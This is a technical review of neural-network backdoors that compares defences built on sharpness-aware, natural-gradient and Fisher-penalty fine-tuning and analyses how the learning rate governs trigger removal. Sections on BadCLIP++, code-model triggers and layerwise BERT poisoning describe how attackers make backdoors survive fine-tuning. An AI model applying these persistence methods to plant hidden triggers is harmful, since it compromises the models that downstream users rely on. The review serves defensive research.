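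The limit applies to the loss from the first stage of training, which covers both clean and poisoned images and so only loosely reflects the loss on triggered images. If a tenth of the images are poisoned and the clean loss stays constant, a rise of 0.1 in the mixed loss means a rise of 1 in the triggered loss. The measurements along the line are better evidence because they track the triggered loss directly.

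### A bound on forgetting

*BadCLIP++* (2026) seeks persistence both through low curvature and by making the network represent triggered images much like genuine images of the attacker's class. Further training on clean images may then reinforce the trigger, because updates that help the network recognize the class also help it assign triggered images to that class.

The paper expresses this as a limit on how much a single clean update can raise the triggered loss. If g_c is the gradient of the clean loss and g_t the gradient of the triggered loss, then

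change in triggered loss ≤ −η(g_t · g_c) + ½κη²‖g_c‖²

where η is the learning rate and κ is an upper limit on the triggered loss's curvature. The dot product g_t · g_c is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The update then cannot raise the triggered loss, provided that

η ≤ 2(g_t · g_c) / (κ‖g_c‖²)

Suppose the clean gradient has length 1, the triggered gradient has length 0.1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.2. The largest learning rate that is safe for the attacker is then 0.04/κ. If κ is the λmax of 1.60 × 10⁵ that *BadCLIP++* reports for its triggered loss, this limit is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The gradient values are invented, but the example shows how small the guaranteed range can be, even for a backdoor that is flatter than competing ones.

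The guarantee also requires the gradients to be properly aligned. The paper proves that their dot product is not negative if triggered images lie close enough to the attacker's class, relative to the separation between that class and the others. But if the dot product is exactly zero, the bound allows some forgetting at any learning rate. The guarantee covers only one update, so it applies to a longer run of fine-tuning only if the conditions hold at every step.

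In practice, the backdoor survived much better than the bound alone can guarantee. Its ASR stayed between 96.32 and 99.99 per cent across four fine-tuning defences. CleanerCLIP, one of these defences, reduced the ASR of the earlier BadCLIP attack from 98.81 to 1.61 per cent but left that of *BadCLIP++* at 96.32 per cent. *BadCLIP++* has about half the triggered λmax of BadCLIP, but it also uses a different trigger and aligns the triggered images more closely with their target, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain comes from flatness.

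### Backdoors do not have to be sharp

Both of these attacks work best when the attacker controls training. An attacker who only contributes poisoned data cannot choose the victim's optimizer but can use SAM on their own model. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this to design triggers that still work when the victim trains on different data. The method seeks flatness in the attacker's model, so its success is not evidence of whether the victim's backdoored network is sharp or flat.

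The reinforcement-learning study provides more direct evidence that a backdoor can work without high sharpness, since SAM removed most of the sharpness and left many of the backdoors as strong or stronger. BackdoorBench's results for attacks such as LF also support this, although those networks weren't trained to be flat. Sharpness may still accompany some backdoors.

This limits what a defender can learn from measuring sharpness. Ma and colleagues propose watching for abnormal spikes or drops in sharpness during training as a sign of an attack. They acknowledge that normal levels vary greatly between tasks and that such changes could have other causes. An attacker who trains with SAM could also suppress the spikes, and someone who downloads only the finished weights has no training record to inspect.

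It also weakens the case for flattening as a general way to remove backdoors. If the backdoored network already sits in a flat region of both the clean and the triggered loss, a defender can flatten the clean loss further without leaving the region where the trigger works. Removal then depends on whether fine-tuning moves the weights far enough in a direction that disables the trigger.

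## Removing triggers with sharpness-aware and curvature-aware fine-tuning

FT-SAM, the defence that Zhu and colleagues built on sharpness-aware minimization, erases backdoors that plain fine-tuning barely weakens. This is the main evidence that flattening the loss on clean data removes backdoors. But FT-SAM also shrinks large weights and makes larger updates than plain fine-tuning, and either of these could explain why the backdoor disappears.

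### A longer climb for larger weights

Ordinary SAM climbs a distance ρ in weight space, whatever the size of the weights. FT-SAM limits the relative change instead. It looks for weights w that solve

min over w of max over e of L(w + e), subject to ‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ρ

where L is the clean loss, e is the perturbation, and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Multiplying by T⁻¹ divides each entry of e by the size of the weight it changes.

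The worst perturbation has an approximate closed form. Write e = Tu, so that the limit becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. For a small move, the loss rises by about u · Tg, where g is the gradient. That rise is largest when u points along Tg, which gives u = ρTg / ‖Tg‖ and therefore

e = ρT²g / ‖Tg‖

FT-SAM then updates w using the gradient at w + e, as ordinary SAM does. Zhu and colleagues use a momentum of 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.0001 for this step.

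Because of the T², the perturbation to a weight grows with the square of the weight's size. The table compares a weight of 3 with a weight of 1, each with a slope of 1 and a curvature of 20, when ρ is 0.1.

| | Weight of 3 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb under ordinary SAM | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Slope after that climb | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Climb under FT-SAM | 0.285 | 0.032 |
| Slope after that climb | 6.7 | 1.6 |

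FT-SAM perturbs the larger weight nine times as far and then moves it about four times as far. The perturbation is temporary and affects the update only by changing the slope, which happens only where the loss is curved. If the clean loss had no curvature along the larger weight, the perturbation would leave the slope at 1, and FT-SAM would move the weight no further than SGD. The scaling therefore targets trigger neurons only if the clean loss depends on their weights.

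The small weight decay is the only part of the update that pulls weights towards zero. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless found that FT-SAM reduced the weight norms in the last convolutional layer, especially in neurons with a high trigger-activated change (TAC). This may be because smaller weights often make the loss flatter. In the two-layer example earlier, the curvature was (a² + b²)v², which falls as a and b shrink.

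### Results on ten attacks

The main experiment used the same settings as the plain fine-tuning described at the start: CIFAR-10, 5 per cent of the training set as clean data, a learning rate of 0.01, and 100 passes. The only new setting was ρ = 2. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for some of the harder attacks and the average over all ten. The preprint and the conference version report the same figures.

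| Attack | Before (%) | Plain fine-tuning (%) | FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 97.71 | 82.22 | 4.91 |
| LF | 99.06 | 93.89 | 3.81 |
| SSBA | 97.07 | 90.04 | 2.80 |
| Input-aware (Dynamic) | 98.35 | 65.85 | 1.07 |
| Trojan | 99.99 | 35.50 | 4.12 |
| Average of ten | 95.71 | 38.81 | 2.47 |

Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24 to 92.10 per cent, but only because two of the backdoored networks started at about 84.5 per cent and improved a lot. In the other eight, clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point on average.

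FT-SAM also worked on other datasets, with ρ raised to 8. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average ASR from 89.64 to 1.16 per cent, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to 41.76 per cent. However, FT-SAM also lowered clean accuracy from 56.35 to 52.18 per cent. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, it reduced average ASR from 97.71 to 0.57 per cent and hardly changed clean accuracy.

The defence needs little clean data. These are averages over the ten CIFAR-10 attacks:

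| Clean data (share of training set) | ASR after plain fine-tuning (%) | ASR after FT-SAM (%) | Clean accuracy after FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 33.3 | 2.3 | 92.5 |
| 5 per cent | 38.8 | 2.5 | 92.1 |
| 1 per cent | 48.3 | 2.2 | 90.4 |

One per cent of the training set is 500 images, or two batches per pass, so 100 passes make about 200 updates. FT-SAM removed the backdoors with that many updates, while plain fine-tuning left many of them in place after a thousand or more.

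The plain fine-tuning results look unstable. For the Trojan attack, the ASR was 99.61 per cent with 10 per cent clean data, 35.50 per cent with 5 per cent, and 99.70 per cent with 1 per cent. More clean data should not make removal harder, so chance probably has a large effect on individual runs. Zhu and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. With FT-SAM, the ASR stayed below 5 per cent in all thirty cases.

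They also varied ρ from 1 to 8 against four attacks, keeping the learning rate at 0.01. Small values could leave part of the backdoor in place, especially for complex attacks such as Blended and LF, but a wide range of values worked. With little clean data, a smaller ρ preserved clean accuracy better.

FT-SAM remained effective when the attacker poisoned less of the training data. It cut average ASR from 92.63 to 3.91 per cent at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, and from 75.59 to 3.21 per cent at 1 per cent. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is unusable at 1 per cent, because all twenty figures that Zhu and colleagues report for plain fine-tuning at that rate are identical to those at 5 per cent. In some cases these figures make fine-tuning appear to raise the ASR, such as from 73.88 to 83.63 per cent for Blended.

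Combining FT-SAM with pruning gave mixed results. After adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), the LF backdoor had an ASR of 26.38 per cent. Plain fine-tuning of the pruned model raised this to 63.33 per cent, whereas FT-SAM lowered it to 4.00 per cent. But when Zhu and colleagues instead pruned the neurons that were least active on clean images and then applied FT-SAM, the ASR was 17.42 per cent for the LF backdoor and 33.76 per cent for a clean-label backdoor. FT-SAM without pruning had brought both below 4 per cent.

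### Rescaling updates by the Fisher matrix

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* uses curvature in a different way. For each clean image, take the gradient s of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ over the images, so its entry for weights i and j is the average product of the slopes along i and j. Its diagonal holds the average squared slopes. The natural-gradient update is

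w ← w − ηF⁻¹g

The natural gradient measures the length of a step by the change in the network's output probabilities, rather than by the change in the weights as SGD does. It can therefore move a weight a long way if the outputs barely depend on that weight.

Suppose the slopes of the average loss along two weights are 1 and 0.01, and the matching diagonal entries of F are 100 and 0.01, with zeros elsewhere. SGD moves the weights by η and 0.01η, but the natural gradient moves them by 0.01η and η. The natural gradient therefore takes the larger step in the flat direction, while SAM adds most to the step in the sharp one. Natural-gradient fine-tuning and FT-SAM thus change the relative step sizes in nearly opposite ways, yet both remove backdoors.

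The full Fisher matrix of a network with millions of weights is too large to invert. The method therefore freezes everything except the last layer, which has 5,120 weights in the CIFAR-10 network. It also adds a penalty that keeps important weights near their original values:

½c · Σ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

where w̄ᵢ is the original weight, F̄ᵢ is its diagonal Fisher entry on clean data, and c is 0.1. A weight that strongly affects clean predictions has a large F̄ᵢ, so moving it costs more.

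The fine-tuning runs for 100 passes over 1 per cent of the training set, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and falls tenfold every 40 passes. The table averages the results over seven attacks.

| Method | Layers tuned | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.0 | 91.5 | – |
| SGD | All | 7.0 | 85.3 | 78.1 |
| SAM | All | 5.9 | 85.7 | 116.3 |
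| Natural gradient | Last | 4.5 | 87.6 | 38.3 |
| Natural gradient | All | 3.7 | 88.0 | 173.2 |

Tuning only the last layer with natural gradient was the fastest method and preserved more clean accuracy than tuning all layers with SGD or SAM. On ImageNet, it took 1,681 seconds, while plain fine-tuning took 2,772. The composite attack, whose trigger combines ordinary image features, was much harder to remove than the others. Its attack success rate was still 24.60 per cent after last-layer tuning.

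In this comparison, SAM improved on SGD by only about one percentage point, whereas FT-SAM improved on plain fine-tuning by 36 points in the tests of Zhu and colleagues. The main reason is that plain fine-tuning worked much better in the natural-gradient paper. With 1 per cent clean data, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes, it reduced the ASR of a Blended backdoor to 4.77 per cent in that paper but only to 87.98 per cent in the tests of Zhu and colleagues. Clean accuracy also fell more in the natural-gradient paper, by 6.5 points compared with 1.4, which suggests that the weights moved further. Some other setting, such as the batch size or the momentum, may account for this.

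### Stuck in a bad minimum, or just slow?

Fine-tuning only the last layer left an average ASR over six attacks of 94.6 per cent with Adam, 89.6 per cent with SAM and 1.2 per cent with the natural gradient. The natural-gradient paper attributes this difference to the single layer being a shallow network, in which SGD-type optimizers tend to get stuck in bad local minima.

This explanation cannot be right for the last layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier on fixed features, and its usual classification loss is convex, so there are no bad local minima for SGD to get stuck in. SGD can still be very slow because the gradients are tiny once the network fits the clean images.

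A longer run supports this, since an optimizer stuck in a minimum would not have kept reducing the ASR. When SGD tuned the last layer for 2,500 passes instead of 100, the ASR fell to 7.13 per cent for Blended, 13.84 per cent for a clean-label attack and 0.26 per cent for SIG. It fell more slowly for other attacks and was still 82.34 per cent for BadNets.

The natural gradient avoids the slowdown by dividing by F. If every clean image produces a slope of −0.01 for a given weight, as can happen when the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, that weight's entry of F is 0.0001 and F⁻¹g is −100. With η = 0.01, SGD moves the weight by 0.0001 and the natural gradient moves it by 1, ten thousand times as far. Using the same learning rate for both optimizers therefore does not make this comparison fair.

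The update rule also requires the inverse of F, but a Fisher matrix for 5,120 weights has no inverse when it is averaged over 500 images, because its rank is at most 500. An implementation has to add a small constant to the diagonal or use some other approximation, and this choice determines how far the weights move in the flattest directions. The published rule includes no such constant, so it does not fully specify the step length.

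### Penalizing the trace

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* adds flatness to the loss itself. Ideally, the defender would penalize λmax, but computing it at every update is expensive. At a minimum, no eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative, so λmax cannot exceed the trace. The method then approximates the Hessian's trace by that of the Fisher matrix, Tr(F), which is the average squared length of the gradients from individual images. The full objective is

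clean loss + c₁ · Tr(F) + ½c₂ · Σ F̄ᵢ(wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

where c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two penalties. The last term protects clean accuracy in the same way as in natural-gradient fine-tuning.

The approximation is poor when a network fits its data very well. In a two-class network that gives the correct label a probability p, the curvature with respect to the score is p(1 − p), but the squared slope is (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the Fisher entry is 99 times too small. (The two would agree on average if the labels were drawn from the network's own probabilities.)

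To save time, the method tunes only the singular values of each layer's weight matrix. It factors the matrix as UΣVᵀ and freezes U and V, which contain directions. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which set how strongly the layer responds along each direction. A convolutional layer with 128 input channels, 256 output channels and 5-by-5 filters has 819,200 weights but only 256 singular values.

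On CIFAR-10, purification took 20.8 seconds plus 3.6 seconds for the decomposition, while tuning all the weights took 91.7 seconds. Across 14 attacks, ASR fell by an average of 95.86 points and clean accuracy by 2.28.

Removing one penalty at a time shows how much each contributes. These are averages over eight attacks:

| Version | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 99.7 | 91.9 |
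| Both penalties | 1.5 | 89.6 |
| No trace penalty | 4.6 | 90.0 |
| No accuracy penalty | 1.4 | 86.9 |

Tuning the singular values without the trace penalty lowered the ASR by about 95 points, and adding the penalty lowered it by another three. Flatness may still have increased without the penalty, but the defender did not need to optimize for it explicitly to get most of the reduction.

A network can have a low ASR and still misclassify many triggered images. After purification, the SIG backdoor had an ASR below 1 per cent, but the network classified only 55.18 per cent of the triggered images correctly. For BadNets, it classified 86.82 per cent correctly.

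The Fisher-information paper also reports that its method beats FT-SAM, but the FT-SAM figures are suspect. This group's two papers have eight GTSRB attacks in common. For these attacks, the later paper's sixteen FT-SAM figures are identical to the earlier paper's figures for adversarial weight masking, a different defence. Many of the CIFAR-10 figures also match. These results should not count as an independent test of FT-SAM.

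### Penalizing the length of the gradient

Lin and colleagues use a related penalty to repair a network after resetting the weights that changed most during clean unlearning. Because plain fine-tuning brought back some of the backdoor at this stage, they replace it with activeness-aware fine-tuning, which minimizes

L(w) + λ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the clean loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since gradients during unlearning had been larger in backdoored networks, they expect smaller gradients to stop the backdoor from returning.

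The gradient of ‖g‖ is Hg / ‖g‖, where H is the Hessian. To avoid computing H, the method takes a short step of length r up the gradient and measures how much the gradient changes. The update direction becomes

(1 − α) · (gradient at w) + α · (gradient at w + rg / ‖g‖), with α = λ/r

This is SAM with a climb of length r when α is 1, and plain fine-tuning when α is 0. In the earlier valley with a curvature of 20, the slope was 1 at the starting point and 3 after a climb of 0.1. With α = 0.5, activeness-aware fine-tuning uses a slope of 2, halfway between the slopes used by SGD and SAM.

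Zhu and colleagues credit FT-SAM's success partly to its larger gradients, which is compatible with Lin and colleagues' aim of suppressing gradients. Penalizing the gradient's length at the current weights leads to updates that use the larger gradient at a point uphill, so the method can take longer steps while it heads for a region where gradients are small.

### Backdoors that come back

A defence may also lower the ASR without erasing what the network learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that purified networks quickly relearned their backdoors when fine-tuned on very few poisoned examples. They attribute this to the purified weights staying too close to the backdoored ones, along a path connecting them in weight space.

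Their remedy, path-aware minimization, replaces SAM's ascent step with a step back towards the backdoored weights. It computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the current weights to move them further from the backdoored network. The method thus targets distance along a particular path rather than flatness.

Relearning is a stricter test than ASR, but it needs a comparison with a benign network. Triggers are easy to learn, so fast relearning indicates a leftover backdoor only if a network that never had one learns the same trigger more slowly.

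### Flatness, weight size or distance

Most of FT-SAM's reduction in ASR appears to come from the ordinary SAM step. When Zhu and colleagues removed the scaling by weight size and reduced ρ to 0.5, average ASR was 4.19 per cent, compared with 2.47 per cent for the full method. The scaling helped most against Trojan, where it lowered the ASR from 14.02 to 4.12 per cent. Against Blended, ordinary SAM did better, with an ASR of 2.44 per cent compared with 4.91 per cent for the full method. So FT-SAM's success does not depend on targeting large weights, although ordinary SAM also tended to perturb neurons with large weights more.

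To test whether smaller weights are enough, they also fine-tuned networks without SAM, using an ordinary penalty γ‖w‖² on the weights. The table shows their results averaged over six attacks.

| Method | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.5 | 92.2 |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.001 | 44.2 | 92.5 |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.005 | 12.2 | 91.7 |
| Weight penalty, γ = 0.01 | 6.5 | 89.9 |
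| FT-SAM | 3.1 | 92.4 |

A penalty of 0.005 achieved most of FT-SAM's reduction in ASR and lowered clean accuracy by less than a point. The best value varied between attacks, though. LF still had an ASR of 33.13 per cent at 0.005, and a penalty of 0.05 ruined the classifier. Shrinking the weights can therefore remove much of a backdoor without searching for flat minima, but FT-SAM removes backdoors more reliably and with less loss of clean accuracy.

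The penalty also moves the weights a long way. At γ = 0.01, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, it shrinks every weight by about 0.2 per cent per update. If the clean loss did not counteract this shrinkage, the weights would shrink to about 14 per cent of their original size after 1,000 updates. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of smaller weights from the effect of how far the weights move.

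Several results suggest that removing a backdoor depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. On the first batch, FT-SAM's gradients in the last convolutional layer were much larger than those of plain fine-tuning, and they grew with ρ. SGD on the last layer slowly removed some backdoors when it ran 25 times as long. Natural-gradient fine-tuning, which takes much larger steps than SGD at the same learning rate, removed them quickly. The direction of the movement also matters. FT-SAM's gradients were largest in the neurons with the highest TAC, which may be how it removes the trigger with so little damage to clean accuracy.

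The evidence for flatness is weaker. Zhu and colleagues analysed weight norms and gradients but did not report the curvature of the loss before and after FT-SAM. In the other two papers, λmax fell sharply whenever fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but it also did so under plain SGD. Pham and colleagues showed that an attacker can defeat FT-SAM by training the backdoor in two stages with SAM, after which FT-SAM left the ASR at 100 per cent. The Fisher-information method worked better against a flatter backdoor. In the Fisher-information paper, the ASR after purification rose from 1.86 to 6.95 per cent as the attacker strengthened a flatness penalty added to BadNets training.

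A direct test would run plain fine-tuning and SAM from the same backdoored network and compare them at points where their weights had moved equally far. If SAM still removed more of the backdoor, the direction of its weight changes would matter. Measuring λmax on the clean loss at the same points would then show whether SAM had also reached a flatter region.

A simpler control would be to tune the learning rate separately for each method, but none of these papers does this for SAM and plain fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 0.01 for every defence, as did the natural-gradient paper for plain fine-tuning. SAM's longer steps may therefore give it an advantage that plain fine-tuning could match with a higher rate.

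## Why the fine-tuning learning rate decides whether a trigger is erased

Most of the evidence on how the learning rate affects backdoor removal dates from 2019 to 2024. In several experiments, the same fine-tuning procedure left a backdoor almost intact at a low rate and erased it at a high one. A higher rate moves the weights further for the same gradients, and above a certain limit it also drives them out of sharp minima. These two effects could explain the difference.

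### Small gradients and short distances

A backdoored network already classifies clean images well, so its gradients on them are tiny and fine-tuning hardly moves the weights. Suppose the gradient for one weight stays at 0.001 for 1,000 updates, with a momentum of 0.9.

| Learning rate | Distance the weight moves | Change to a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.2 per cent |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 per cent |
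| 0.1 | 1 | 200 per cent |

Real gradients shrink as the fit improves and often change sign between batches, so the weights would move a shorter distance in practice. But even when every update pushes the weights in a useful direction, a low rate can fail because the run ends too soon. The total learning rate, which is the sum of the rates over all updates, roughly indicates how far a run can move the weights. Either a tenfold higher rate or ten times as many updates would multiply this total by ten.

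### When updates overshoot the minimum

On the quadratic loss ½λw², the gradient is λw, so one update of gradient descent gives

w ← w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each update therefore multiplies the weight's signed distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is above 2/λ, this factor is below −1, so each update moves the weight to the other side of the minimum and further away from it.

| Curvature | Limit 2/λ | Factor at η = 0.01 | Factor at η = 0.1 |
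|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 100 | 0.02 | 0 | −9 |
| λ = 5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.01, both directions are stable, and the sharp one reaches its minimum in a single step. At 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the sharp direction grows to 59 in five steps, while the same error in the flat direction shrinks to 0.00003. A momentum of 0.9 raises the highest stable rate to 0.038 in the sharp direction and 0.76 in the flat one, so the sharp direction is still unstable at 0.1. The loss of a real network isn't quadratic, so the weights may settle again if they reach a region of lower curvature.

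The λ in this calculation is the curvature of the clean loss, because that is the loss the defender minimizes. Where the clean loss is flat, the factor is 1 at every learning rate and the weight does not change, however sharp the triggered loss is. Instability can remove a trigger directly only if the clean loss is sharp along the weights the trigger depends on.

A large learning rate could also remove a trigger indirectly. Overshooting in any sharp direction raises the clean loss, which produces larger gradients for every weight that the clean task uses. The network then has to relearn part of the task from images without triggers, which could change weights that the trigger shares. If this happens, we would expect clean accuracy to drop at first.

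Whether ordinary fine-tuning is unstable depends on which published sharpness values are right. With a momentum of 0.9, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 is unstable when λmax is above 380. The natural-gradient paper reports values of 564 to 716 for its backdoored networks, so fine-tuning them at 0.01 should have pushed their weights out of the minimum. BackdoorBench's clean λmax of 176.2 for WaNet is below the limit at 0.01 but far above the limit of 38 at 0.1.

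### Early evidence from watermarks and BERT

The owner of a network can watermark it by training it to give secret wrong answers to chosen inputs, then use those answers to identify a stolen copy. Such a watermark is in effect a backdoor. *REFIT* (2019) showed that an adversary with little training data can remove several types of watermark by fine-tuning with a well-designed learning-rate schedule. To preserve accuracy, the method also uses unlabelled data and penalizes changes to weights that matter to the original task.

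Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, studied the same effect in BERT, a language model that users download and fine-tune for their own tasks. They credit Kurita and colleagues (2020) with discovering that a higher learning rate can erase a backdoor in such a model. In their main experiment, the attacker trains the released weights so that a rare word piece such as "cf" makes the model classify a film review as negative. The user then fine-tunes the model in three passes over clean reviews.

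BERT is normally fine-tuned at learning rates between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. These are much lower than the rates for image classifiers because the standard recipe uses Adam, which can take nearly full-size steps even when gradients are tiny. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, every backdoor that Li, Song and colleagues tested survived. The backdoors began to fade at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and at 7 × 10⁻⁵ the attack success rate fell below 50 per cent for BadNets and for RIPPLe, an earlier attack designed to survive fine-tuning.

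At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the ASR was 12.0 per cent for BadNets and 18.0 for RIPPLe, not far above the 8.9 per cent of positive reviews that an unpoisoned model misclassified. Clean accuracy was still 90.4 and 91.0 per cent respectively, compared with 92.5 for the unpoisoned model. At higher rates, the model no longer learned the task properly.

Their own attack, layerwise poisoning, was more durable, with an ASR of 56.5 per cent even after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. Ordinary poisoning stores most of the backdoor in BERT's upper layers, which fine-tuning changes much more than the lower ones. Layerwise poisoning counters this first mechanism by attaching a classifier to the output of every layer and training each classifier to respond to the trigger, so that the lower layers carry the backdoor too.

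The same learning rate can have very different effects on different data. The table shows the ASR of spam filters after fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁵ on each of two e-mail collections.

| Attacker's data | User's data | BadNets (%) | RIPPLe (%) | Layerwise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 |
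| Lingspam | Enron | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Enron is larger than Lingspam, so three passes over it involve more updates and a higher total learning rate. This may partly explain why backdoors survived less often there. Even layerwise poisoning failed when the attacker used Lingspam and the user fine-tuned on Enron.

### From 0.0001 to 0.1 in image classifiers

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) varied the learning rate over a much wider range in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*. In their hardest setting, a user downloads a backdoored PreActResNet18 and fine-tunes it on a clean copy of its entire training set, twenty times as much data as a defender with 5 per cent has.

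At a learning rate of 0.0001, the attack success rate (ASR) was still high after 100 passes. At 0.001, fine-tuning gradually erased the trigger over 100 passes, and at 0.1 it erased the trigger within one pass. The next table gives the total learning rate for CIFAR-10, assuming batches of 256 as in the original training.

| Learning rate | Passes | Total learning rate | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
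| 0.0001 | 100 | 2 | Survives |
| 0.001 | 100 | 20 | Fades gradually |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20 | Disappears |

The two runs that weakened the backdoor have the same total, although one used a hundred times the learning rate of the other. Distance alone could therefore explain most of this result, without instability. The comparison is rough because gradients change during a run. A high rate may also increase them by disturbing the clean task, and clean accuracy did fall at the higher rates.

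To recover that accuracy, Sha and colleagues combine high and low rates in a schedule they call super-fine-tuning. For the first ten passes, the rate repeatedly rises linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. For the remaining passes, it cycles between 0.0003 and 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low rates let it fit the clean images well.

If the learning rate averages half its peak in the first phase, it sums to about 98 over those ten passes. The 90 passes in the second phase add only about 11. The schedule therefore moves the weights mostly in the first phase and refines them in the second.

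Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, super-fine-tuning lowered the ASR from 99.8 to 8.1 per cent with a clean accuracy of about 93.7 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning at the network's original training rate left it at 97.8 per cent after 100 passes. (The paper gives that original rate as 0.001 in one place and implies 0.0001 in another, so it is unclear which rate this baseline used.)

The schedule needed a higher peak learning rate when clean data was scarce. A peak of 0.1 lowered the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 4.4 per cent with 20 per cent of the training set, but the same peak left it at 95.4 per cent with 10 per cent of the set. Less data means fewer updates per pass, so the learning rates summed over all updates in the high-rate phase came to about 20 with the larger sample and 10 with the smaller one.

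Raising the peak to 0.3 brings that total to about 30, and 10 per cent of the data was then enough. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, raising the peak from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the ASR of the Blended backdoor from 98.8 to 0.4 per cent. But the higher peak reduced clean accuracy, for example from 91.9 to 88.1 per cent in the Blended network on CIFAR-10.

A network can retain some trace of a backdoor even when the ASR is low. After fine-tuning had cut the ASR of a BadNets backdoor to 7.3 per cent, Sha and colleagues trained the network on poisoned data again. It relearned the backdoor in two passes, whereas a network that had never been backdoored needed seven to reach a similar ASR. They found that backdoors were also easy to restore after the other defences they tested.

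### Attack success and accuracy as a curve

Fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves both the network's clean accuracy and its backdoor. As the rate rises, the attack success rate (ASR) often falls before clean accuracy does, which leaves a range of rates that weaken the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Above that range, accuracy drops quickly.

Lin and colleagues measured part of such a curve for the second stage of their defence, which fine-tunes a network after resetting suspect weights to zero. They used 5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data and averaged the results over eight attacks.

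| Learning rate | Average clean accuracy (%) | Average ASR (%) | Blended ASR (%) | LF ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91.83 | 15.37 | 29.33 | 37.03 |
| 0.001 | 92.50 | 7.12 | 15.19 | 11.98 |
| 0.01 | 91.70 | 2.18 | 2.61 | 2.64 |
| 0.1 | 79.43 | 6.69 | 0.57 | 3.50 |

The best learning rate is 0.01. Raising it to 0.1 lowers accuracy by 12 points, and at 0.001 the Blended and LF backdoors partly survive. About three quarters of the rise in average attack success rate (ASR) at 0.1 comes from the Trojan attack, whose ASR reached 32.87 per cent. That network's clean accuracy was only 73.83 per cent, so it may have assigned some triggered images to the attacker's class through ordinary errors.

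Unlike a curve for plain fine-tuning, this one shows how much of the Blended and LF backdoors came back, because resetting the weights had already reduced their ASR to zero. At a low learning rate, the network may regain its accuracy mainly by repairing the damaged weights while the others hardly change, which would let the remaining parts of the backdoor work again. Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 without a reset left the ASR at 96.11 per cent for Blended and 78.44 per cent for LF.

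The curve also depends on the number of updates, the amount of clean data, the optimizer and the schedule. Testing two defences at a single shared rate compares only one point on each curve, and that rate may suit one defence much better than the other.

### A theorem on how backdoors fade

Many deployed networks receive regular updates on new data, which could erase a backdoor without anyone looking for it. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) analyse this theoretically and experimentally in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*. Their theorem assumes the clean loss and the triggered loss are both strongly convex, meaning each curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, σ_c for the clean loss and σ_t for the triggered loss.

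Let α be the poisoning rate, w* the weights that minimize the clean loss, and w_mix the weights that minimize the mixed loss. If g_t is the gradient of the triggered loss at w*, the distance between the two minima is at most

α‖g_t‖ / (ασ_t + (1 − α)σ_c)

The defender starts at w_mix and fine-tunes on clean data, with a learning rate at update k of

η = 1 / (σ_c k)

According to the theorem, the weights come within a distance ε of w* after

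αγ_t / (ε(ασ_t + (1 − α)σ_c))

updates, where γ_t is an upper limit on the triggered loss's curvature. For example, if α = 0.1, γ_t = 10, ε = 0.01 and both minimum curvatures are 1, this takes 100 updates. A corollary states that this schedule, which starts high and then falls, gives the fastest convergence to w*.

Assuming strong convexity excludes the hardest cases of backdoor removal. It implies that the clean loss has only one minimum and slopes down towards it from every other point, so clean data alone determines every weight, including those that the trigger uses. But if a trigger neuron outputs zero on all clean images, changing its outgoing weights does not affect the clean loss. Then σ_c is zero and the learning rate in the theorem is undefined.

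The schedule is also unrealistic when curvature varies widely. Suppose the clean loss has a curvature of 100 in its sharpest direction and 0.01 in its flattest. The learning rate then starts at 100 and stays above the stability limit of 0.02 for 5,000 updates. The theory still holds because the weights are confined to a bounded region, but in a deep network such a rate would destroy the classifier.

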